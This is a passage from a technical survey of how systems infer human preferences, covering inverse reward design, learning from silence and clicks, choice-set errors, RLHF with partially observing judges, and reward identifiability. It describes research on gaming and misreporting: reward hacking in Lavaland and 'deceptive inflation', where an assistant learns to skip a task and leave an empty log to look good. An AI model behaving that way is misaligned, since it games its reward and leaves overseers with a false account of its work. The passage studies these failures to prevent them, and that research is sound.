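Suppose the robot in the vase example is walking straight at the vase and Alice switches it off. Carrying on would have earned $9 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty for breaking the vase, and standing still earns nothing. With $\beta = 1$, someone indifferent to vases would press the switch about once in 8,000 times, while someone with a penalty of 50 would practically always press it. One press therefore raises the probability that the vase matters from 10% to 99.9%. If Alice also hits the switch by accident one time in a hundred, the posterior is only 92%. (The off-switch game, which a later section covers, asks when a machine would let her press it.)

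Comparisons are the only feedback in the table for which the robot can know for certain which options the person chose from. A demonstrator, by contrast, chooses from a set that nobody has written down. Jeon and colleagues see this as a trade-off, because people can search through far more possibilities in their heads than anyone could show them, but the designer has to guess what those possibilities were.

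The options also determine what the feedback can be evidence of. In one example, a robot must cross a room with a rug. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal can reveal that the person wants the robot to stay off the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration does give information about the goal, because the person could have stopped somewhere else. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have asked for that directly. Linguists call this inference from unused alternatives pragmatic reasoning, and it follows from the denominator of the formula.

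The robot can combine feedback of any type by multiplying the likelihoods, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. In a case study on motion planning for a robot arm, Jeon and colleagues started with 1,371 candidate weightings of speed, distance from a person and distance from a table. They narrowed these down using a reward function written for two scenes, then one improved trajectory, then one comparison. All the remaining weightings gave the correct trajectory in those two scenes and in two new ones.

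The independence assumption fails when people can choose how to give feedback, since someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could do either while a robot crossed a map with lava. On one map, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. A robot that took the rejected type of feedback into account became more certain that lava was bad and lost less reward on new maps. The extra inference backfired when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random.

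### Written goals

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand seems to have told the robot everything. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written function as one more piece of evidence. They call it the proxy reward. The engineer has certain situations in mind, chooses numbers that make the robot behave well in them, and may never think about others. They assume that an engineer with true reward function $r$ writes the proxy $\tilde r$ with probability

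$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment the engineer had in mind, and $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$ is the probability that a robot pursuing the proxy $\tilde r$ there follows trajectory $\xi$. Of all the proxies the engineer could have written, they are likely to choose one that produces good behaviour in training by their true standards.

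Two candidates for the true reward function might agree about grass, dirt and the target but disagree about lava. If the training environment contains no lava, every proxy produces lava-free behaviour there, and both candidates give that behaviour the same score. The engineer's proxy is then equally likely under either candidate, so the robot's belief about lava stays at the prior. Even an explicit zero for lava in the proxy would not be evidence that lava is harmless, because that number had no effect on the behaviour the engineer saw in training.

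Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a collection of grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a target to reach, and the test maps had lava in 5% of their cells. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate reading for each type of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that gave matching readings everywhere in the training map but differed on lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A robot that treated the proxy reward as the true goal could then head for lava as if it were the target. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy reward without doing what the reward's author wanted. In the hardest version, the robot had no terrain readings, only 50 numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain.

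A posterior over reward functions doesn't protect a robot that plans with the posterior mean, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew samples from the posterior and planned for the worst of them, choosing the worst sample separately for each time step. This method needs a reference point for rewards. If the scale happens to give one action zero reward under every sample, the planner takes a different action only if that action's reward is above zero under all of them. Setting the reward of the average cell on the training trajectory to zero worked best.

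The resulting robot reliably avoided lava when it had terrain readings, and it also did well with a proxy fitted directly to the 50 numbers. Both it and the literal robot did worse when the proxy depended on a terrain classifier, because a classifier that has never seen lava may label some of it as target. The researchers point out that worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava.

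Two follow-up papers collect more information from the engineer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot ask the engineer further questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the engineer write a separate proxy for each training environment, which is easier than finding one that works in all of them, and combines the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods. All this work assumes that the engineer's mistakes are random. If the engineer forgets the same thing in every environment, the combined result will be wrong too.

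### The state of the world

People also leave evidence when they are not trying to communicate, as with the unbroken vase. Shah and colleagues write the likelihood of the state $s_0$ that the robot finds on arrival as a sum over its possible pasts:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{s_{-T},\, a_{-T},\, \ldots,\, a_{-1}} P(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, choosing between the straight route and the detour by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. If she is indifferent to the vase, the routes are worth 9 and 7.29 to her, so she takes the detour with probability 0.15. If she cares about the vase, with a penalty of 50 for breaking it, she almost always takes the detour. A robot that finds the vase unbroken can therefore raise its probability that she cares from 10% to 42%, or to 83% after two crossings, without seeing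 her walk. If the vase stands in a corner that she has no reason to visit, it survives whether or not she cares, and the probability stays at 10%.

Shah and colleagues compared a robot that learns in this way with robots that simply avoid changing things. In one test, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot that penalised any change from the original state broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The learning robot walked round it. In another test, the learning robot was given no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some trees. It started picking apples, which none of the other robots did.

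It also kept a train supplied with batteries after finding the train running and one battery gone. But the reward function it inferred included a dislike of batteries, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries leaves nearly the same traces as someone who wants the train to run.

The method failed when a vase was far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. It learned a weight close to zero for broken vases, so the robot walked through the vase. Shah and colleagues had searched for the most probable reward function because sampling the posterior was slow and noisy, but a full posterior would not have supplied the missing evidence about whether Alice cared about the vase.

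These tests used grids small enough for a computer to enumerate the possible pasts. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the enumeration with neural networks that learn which features matter and simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a specific skill when given a single state from an optimal performance of it.

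### Silence

The intact vase is evidence because careless walking would have broken it. Silence is evidence in the same way if the person would have objected to a mistake. Suppose an assistant has written ten letters in a formal tone and the user has corrected none. Either the user wants this tone and all ten are right, or the user doesn't and all ten are wrong. The assistant started by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. The user corrects a wrong letter 30% of the time and a right one 2% of the time, by mistake or on a whim.

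If the user decides about each letter independently, the probability of ten silences is $0.7^{10} = 0.028$ when the letters are wrong and $0.98^{10} = 0.817$ when they are right. The posterior probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.817}{0.817 + 0.028} = 0.97$$

This assumes that the user reads every letter. If the user instead reads each letter with an independent probability of one tenth, the correction rates fall to 3% and 0.2%. The likelihoods of ten silences become $0.97^{10} = 0.737$ and $0.998^{10} = 0.980$, and the posterior is only 57%. Getting back to 97% would take about 118 silences.

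Silence is even weaker evidence when the user's attention is correlated across letters. If there is a 90% chance that the user never opens any of the letters and a 10% chance that the user reads them all, ten silences give a posterior of 52%. A longer run of silences does not raise it, because each additional silence is mainly evidence that the user is not reading the letters.

Unlike silence, a correction is equally strong evidence whether the user reads every letter or one in ten. It is 15 times as likely for a wrong letter as for a right one, because the chance that the user reads the letter multiplies both rates and cancels in their ratio. One correction therefore raises the probability that the letters are wrong from 50% to 94%. A system needs a model of the user's attention to learn from silence, but can often learn from corrections without one.

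### Learning from copies and clicks

Most answers in chatbot companies' logs drew no reaction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on such logs. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's outputs. It usually learns from explicit ratings or comparisons, but here the only signal is whether the user copied the answer.

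Copying an answer suggests that the user was satisfied, but no event in the log reliably marks dissatisfaction, since a user can read a good answer and move on. The chance that a satisfied user reacts also varies with the type of answer. People copy useful facts into their notes, but they rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they liked it. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will therefore learn to give conversational answers low scores.

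Wang and colleagues give each answer two hidden properties: whether the user liked it, and whether the user was disposed to react to it. A copy occurs only when both hold. Write $y$ for the probability that the user liked the answer and $t$ for the probability of the disposition to react. If the two are independent for a given answer, then

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1 - yt}$$

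Suppose $y$ is the probability that a user likes an answer, and $t$ is the probability that they copy an answer they like. If $y = 0.6$ and the user doesn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it falls to 0.43 when $t = 0.5$, but only to 0.59 when $t = 0.05$. ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate $y$ and another to estimate $t$. In each round, it uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer, then trains both networks with those probabilities as weights.

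The researchers prove that the training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the logs record only how often people copy, which is the product $yt$. A 10% copying rate could mean that the assistant pleases everyone and users copy one answer in ten, or that it pleases one user in ten and each of them copies. More logs of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, so distinguishing them requires assumptions built into the networks.

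The tests used three data sets with explicit ratings, from which the researchers simulated copying. They then checked how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect):

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
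| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Turning off either of the two corrections lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 0.685 or less. A competing method, SelectMix, had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The corrected method's advantage over the naive method was largest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers received a reaction and 0.10 when 90% did.

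Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests. Its score on the safety benchmark HarmBench was 0.926 with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best competitor and 0.838 with the naive method. These results come from a simulation in which copying an answer always meant the user was satisfied. Real users also copy answers for other reasons, such as showing a colleague how bad one is, and the researchers leave such noisy signals to future work.

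### When the assumed options are wrong

The likelihood of any choice depends on what else the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

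A robot that is wrong about which options a person had can even infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava but can only demonstrate routes that cross three or four cells of it, so they pick the route with three. The robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: each cell of lava is worth −1 to the person, or +1. With the correct options and $\beta = 1$, the probability that the person dislikes lava rises to 73%. If the robot instead assumes the options were routes with zero, one, two or three cells, the person seems to have picked the most lava available, and the probability falls to 5%.

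Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in simulated grids with lava. They compared a robot that knew the person's options with one that assumed the wrong options, and recorded how much true reward the error cost, which they call regret. Negative regret means that the error happened to help. Each row averages 24 cases:

| Options the robot assumes | Is the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
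|---|---|---|
| some of the person's options and no others | yes | 0.04 |
| all of the person's options and some others | yes | −0.04 |
| some of the person's options and some others | yes | −0.001 |
| all of the person's options and some others | no | 0.228 |
| some of the person's options and some others | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't matter. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In those cases, as in the lava example, the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers.

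The first two rows cancel because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, provided the person would make the same choice from either set. Expected regret is therefore zero when both versions of each error are equally common. There is little reason to expect this balance in practice, since designers tend to overlook the same human limitations repeatedly. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean "end". The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided both the lava and the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

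The researchers suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, because that makes the disasters in the last row less likely. The inference can still be wrong, though. If the robot in the lava example adds the four-cell route to its list, it still assigns a probability of only 12% to the person disliking lava. The researchers' analysis also implies that a larger set makes a wrong model harder to detect. A robot can detect that its model is wrong when it observes a choice it had assumed was impossible, and then fall back on safe behaviour, but this will happen less often the more options it allows for.

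### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person comparing two trajectories may also be wrong about what they contain. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, in which people compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model learns to score well on the reward model. Standard RLHF assumes that the judge sees everything relevant. Lang and colleagues assume instead that a judge who sees observations $o$ forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about what really happened, and compares expected returns under that belief:

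$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{B(\xi \mid o)}[G(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{B(\xi \mid o')}[G(\xi)]\right)\right)}$$

where $G(\xi)$ is the true return of trajectory $\xi$. If the system ignores the belief, it learns how good each trajectory looks instead of how good it is.

Suppose an assistant installs software and leaves a log for the judge. As illustrative rewards, a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. Half of all attempts succeed. By default the log shows only errors, so success leaves it empty. The assistant can also switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but takes the judge time to read, which subtracts 1 from the reward. Let $q$ be the probability the judge assigns to a successful installation after seeing an empty log.

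| Behaviour | True value | Value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | $3q - 1$ |
| Install with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | $6q$ |

The assistant learns to skip the installation and leave an empty log if the judge is trusting, with $q$ above 0.25, and to produce long logs that nobody wants if the judge is more sceptical. It does not learn the best behaviour at any value of $q$. Lang and colleagues trained an agent in a model of this kind and found the same switch from detailed logging to skipping, close to the threshold that their theory predicted.

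They call the first failure deceptive inflation, meaning that the judge overestimates the policy more than the truly best policy and therefore prefers it. The second is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to keep the judge from underestimating it. Their main theorem is that if the judge sees a fixed observation for each state and RLHF settles on a worse policy than the best one, at least one of these failures has occurred. The proof is short. Let $J$ be the true expected return of a policy, $J_{obs}$ its expected return as the judge sees it, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the judge overestimates and underestimates it. By definition,

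$$J_{obs} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

A policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse has a higher $J_{obs}$ and a lower $J$. So it must have a higher $E^+$ than the best policy, a lower $E^-$, or both.

The proposed remedy is to include the judge's belief in the likelihood. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the judge's belief found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons in that case didn't determine the answer.

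They also work out when comparisons do determine it. Suppose some function $G'$ averages to zero under the judge's belief for every possible observation. Adding $G'$ to the true return changes none of the judge's choices, so no amount of data can rule $G'$ out unless no reward function could produce it. In the graphics-software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases, so a reward function that rewards suppression fits the data as well as one that penalises it. This ambiguity disappears in the example with detailed logging.

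If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. But in a realistic setting nobody knows the belief even approximately, and people don't have probability distributions over everything a software agent might have done. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe the judge's belief with a short list of features. On seeing an observation $o$, the judge assigns a strength $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ to each feature $\omega$. The feedback is the weighted sum $\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o) R_\omega$, where $R_\omega$ is how much the judge likes feature $\omega$.

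One example comes from an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. On video, a hand held in front of the ball sometimes looked as if it had grasped it, so the judges approved. A system that knows what the judges believed can attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering. It can learn how much weight the judges give to every feature if their beliefs vary enough across observations. If every video that seems to show a grasp also seems to show a smooth movement, the system can't determine from their approval which of the two they like.

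Lang and Forré show that the system can use a richer set of features in place of the judge's exact ones if some linear map translates it into the judge's features in a way that matches the judge's beliefs, and if the judge's feedback still determines the return. They suggest looking for such a set in the internal representations of large pretrained models. The paper is theoretical, so whether those representations track what a judge believes is an open empirical question.

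Judges also have beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller choosing between a quick path and a slower one. The quick path is better for an agent that will act optimally afterwards, but preferring it can produce a worse policy if the trained agent makes mistakes further along. In the paper's human study, people's beliefs about the agent's capabilities affected their preferences. Modelling the judge using only what happened on the screen would therefore lead to wrong inferences from those preferences.

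The learning system may also have an incomplete view. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers reward models that score only the current observation. Such a model gives the same score to two histories that end in the same observation, even if they differ in ways that matter to the user. The paper instead proposes scoring the system's probability distribution over hidden states, which the system updates throughout the history. The system learns its update rules from data, so mistakes in those rules carry over into the inferred reward.

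## What behaviour cannot settle

Two ambiguities would remain even if a system could watch a person for ever and see everything the person saw. First, several reward functions can lead the person to behave in exactly the same way, even if the system's human model is correct. Second, if the system must also infer the human model, it can't separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, because behaviour depends on both. Watching the person in new situations can remove much of the first ambiguity, but not the second.

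### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best actions unchanged, as does adding a constant to every reward if the task never ends. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider these differences superficial, like the difference between counting money in dollars and in cents.

Some of this ambiguity depends on how the person is modelled. A strictly optimal person could have a reward of zero everywhere, but a Boltzmann-rational person with that reward would choose at random, so a long run of purposeful choices rules it out. If β is known, Boltzmann-rational choices also reveal the scale of the rewards.

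Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and is zero wherever the task ends. Then replace the reward function $r$, which may here also depend on the next state $s'$, by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential of each state along a route is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

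$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every route from the same starting state changes in value by the same amount, so neither an optimal nor a Boltzmann-rational person would behave differently.

In the vase example, if the penalty for breaking the vase is 2, the straight route is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$ and the detour 7.29. If the spot where Alice stands after breaking the vase is then given a potential of 5, and everywhere else 0, the step that breaks the vase earns $-2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 2.5$ and the next step earns $10 - 5 = 5$. The straight route is still worth $2.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 7$, so Alice still takes the detour, although the new reward function gives her points for breaking the vase.

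A robot crossing the same room would take the detour with either reward function. But if it had only enough charge for one step, it would stay where it is with the true rewards, because stepping forward gives a reward of −2, whereas with the shaped rewards it would step forward and break the vase for a gain of 2.5. The task now ends in a state whose potential isn't zero, so the potentials no longer cancel.

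Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains. They assume a person who receives a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, which leads to a policy of the Boltzmann form. Let $v(s)$ be the total future reward, including the bonus, that the person expects from state $s$. For any observed policy $\pi$ and any choice of $v$ at all, exactly one reward function produces both:

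$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

With 100 states and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to infer. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for the overall value of each state.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

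Whether any of this matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call an ambiguity tolerable for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. They worked out what unlimited data of different kinds would leave open:

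| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Policy of a person who always acts optimally | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β | potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards of steps that nobody can reach |
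| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any pieces of trajectories | only the rewards of impossible steps |

All four kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they come from, but comparisons without any noise may not be. Noise usually makes data less informative, but here it can show how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another. With β = 1, someone who chooses one trajectory over another 73% of the time values it one point more, and someone who chooses it 95% of the time values it about three points more. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of their preferences. If a traveller always chooses a window seat over an aisle seat and an aisle seat over a middle seat, their choices don't show whether they would give up an aisle seat for an even chance of a window or a middle seat. A planner needs to know this whenever outcomes are uncertain.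 People's errors reveal the strength of their preferences only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula and the same comparison is repeated often enough to measure the percentages.

The ambiguity can do more damage when the system uses the reward function somewhere new. Suppose people slip half the time when they cross a wet floor, and that crossing is worth 2 if they stay upright and −4 if they slip. The average is −1. A reward function with the two numbers swapped has the same average, so it predicts the same choices on this floor. On a dry floor, where nobody slips, crossing is worth 2 under the first function and −4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits all the old choices and gives the action that average reward in the new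 environment.

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that such reward functions exist, but a good prior may make them improbable. It also requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If they depend only on the state and the action, this source of ambiguity disappears, though potential shaping can still make different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Watching the same person elsewhere

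Observing a person in several environments helps because immediate rewards and future prospects then combine differently. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which someone always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is slightly rewarding too. After the experimenter moves some walls, the person prefers y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away. This shows that y has some value, and roughly how much.

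If an experimenter could rearrange the world freely, a few environments would be enough to estimate a person's rewards. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by offering direct choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each time. For each remaining state, they then let the person choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The value of α at which the person switches gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. One environment can test all states at once, so measuring 1,000 states to a precision of 0.01 would take about 27 environments. When the experimenter can only move the walls of a maze, they instead choose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible.

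Cao and colleagues show that for their noisier person, two environments are typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. The environments must differ enough in what the actions lead to or in how much the person discounts the future. If they are almost the same, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the rewards. The theorem also provides a check, since if no reward function fits the behaviour in both environments, either the person's rewards have changed or the human model is wrong.

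*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced assistance games, lets the person help resolve the machine's uncertainty. However, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains if the person and machine work together on only one task.

### Wants and mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and treat the human model $h$, which they call a planner, as a second unknown. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = h(r)$ and must infer both $h$ and the reward function $r$.

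Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Suppose Alice walks to the door, usually going round the vase but occasionally bumping into it when she is tired. Each of these pairs predicts everything she does:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| plans ahead, but makes mistakes when tired | good to reach the door, bad to break the vase | help her to the door and protect the vase |
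| does what Alice does, whatever the rewards are | zero everywhere | anything, since nothing matters |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | copy her, mistakes included |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | avoid doing what she does |
| plans ahead to get the opposite of what it is told to want, with the same mistakes | bad to reach the door, good to break the vase | keep her from the door and break the vase |

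If Alice never made mistakes, the last planner would perfectly minimise the opposite reward. Observing her in new environments doesn't help distinguish the pairs, because all five also predict the same behaviour there. Their likelihoods are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule, so the odds between them stay the same as in the prior. If the prior favours the first pair over the last by 1,000 to 1, the odds remain 1,000 to 1 however long she is observed.

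Without any assumption about the planner, the potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues' (2017) study of machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret (how far it falls short of the best policy) at least half the maximum possible. Suppose a machine must press one of two buttons, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, for pressing a button with a reward of −1 when the other has a reward of 1. A machine that flips a coin can have an expected regret of 1, and any other policy can do worse. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show that such a reward function is likely.

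### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. A simplicity prior does this formally, giving each hypothesis a probability that falls with the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a prior would favour the wrong pairs:

1. Any pair that fits contains a description of the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
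2. The second, third and fourth pairs in the table need that program and only a few more instructions, so they are close to the minimum.
3. The sensible pair also has to describe which actions are mistakes and how large they are, so it is longer.
4. The last pair is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about as long as the sensible one.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes millions of symbols. The second and fourth steps therefore need a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers, are short. This requirement seems mild, since ordinary programming languages meet it. Pairs that are "about as long" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit halves the prior,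 a 20-bit difference makes one pair about a million times as likely as the other. Whether the sensible pair or its opposite has the higher prior depends on whether maximising or minimising is the shorter instruction in the chosen language.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree within and between cultures about what counts as a mistake, which would be less likely if a simple rule separated mistakes from wants.

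In the NeurIPS reviews (2018) of the submitted paper, one reviewer objected that this assumption had no justification and that the constant hidden in "about as long" could be very large. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and later found the reply about the assumption convincing.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. The second pair scores just as well when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because the unwanted pairs make one of the two trivial. Requiring both to be equally complex excludes the three simple pairs in the table, but other artificial pairs could split the complexity evenly between planner and reward function.

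The same argument applies to physics, since physicists could divide the history of the universe into trivial laws and initial conditions that encode every later event, but they can tolerate an ambiguity between theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, and engineers could use either one. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine will act differently depending on which one it uses. In an example from the comments, someone drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Drinking the coffee is a mistake under one account of this person's preferences, and avoiding heroin is the mistake under another, since the person would probably keep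 taking it after trying it.

### Why predicting people is not enough

Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task was to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered this simplified problem wide open.

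A perfect model of a person's behaviour would only let the system imitate them. To do better than the person, the system must know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Making the model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't help, because a model that wrongly divides behaviour into wants and mistakes can predict just as well as one that divides it correctly. Looking for what the brain optimises doesn't help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which isn't what people want a machine to pursue for them.

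Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in narrow tasks despite the ambiguity, because people choose fairly well in them and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano expects the approach to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In these broader tasks, people's decisions have consequences far beyond what a simple model covers, and much of the reason for using a machine is to improve on those decisions.

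### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions. For example, *Normative assumptions*, a blog post about regret, notes that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a value.

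One could assume that people are right when they say they regret something. *Normative assumptions* applies this to a person who may or may not want a sword. If they avoid the sword and then say they wanted it, the system can conclude that they act against their own wishes. If their actions keep matching what they say, it can conclude that they are probably rational. A planner that is rational about swords and irrational about speech could still explain everything, but it is more complicated, so the simplicity prior now favours the sensible explanation. A second *Normative assumptions* post extends the idea from regret to people's answers in general. Those answers are sometimes inconsistent, though, and the post concedes that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which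 choice was rational after hearing an argument.

Psychology could provide another assumption. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a prior based on resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Under this prior, many mistakes result from saving effort, as when people act out of habit to avoid planning. The prior gives more weight to decisions that people made after long thought, and it lets a system infer a goal from a failed plan. It also rules out the planner that pursues the opposite of what it wants, because that planner uses its effort badly.

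This reply itself adds a normative assumption, that people use their thinking to get what they want, though that seems reasonable. The practical difficulty is greater, because the prior has to specify which shortcuts people take in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that explaining biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

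A system could also start with tasks where people's goals are known. If players have agreed to try to win a game of chess, their losing moves show what kinds of mistakes they make. The system could learn a planner from such tasks and use it to infer rewards elsewhere, as the next section describes. This replaces the missing assumption with two others: that the players really want to win, and that people make similar mistakes in chess and in the rest of life.

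Looking inside the decision process might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations, although their reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this only works if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names.

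### Is there a reward function to find?

The arguments so far assume that people have a reward function, even if nobody can find it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single scale can rank all outcomes, and the true utility function a system tries to estimate doesn't exist. A probability distribution over utility functions doesn't solve this problem, because it can express uncertainty about which utility function a person has but can't represent the possibility that the person has none.

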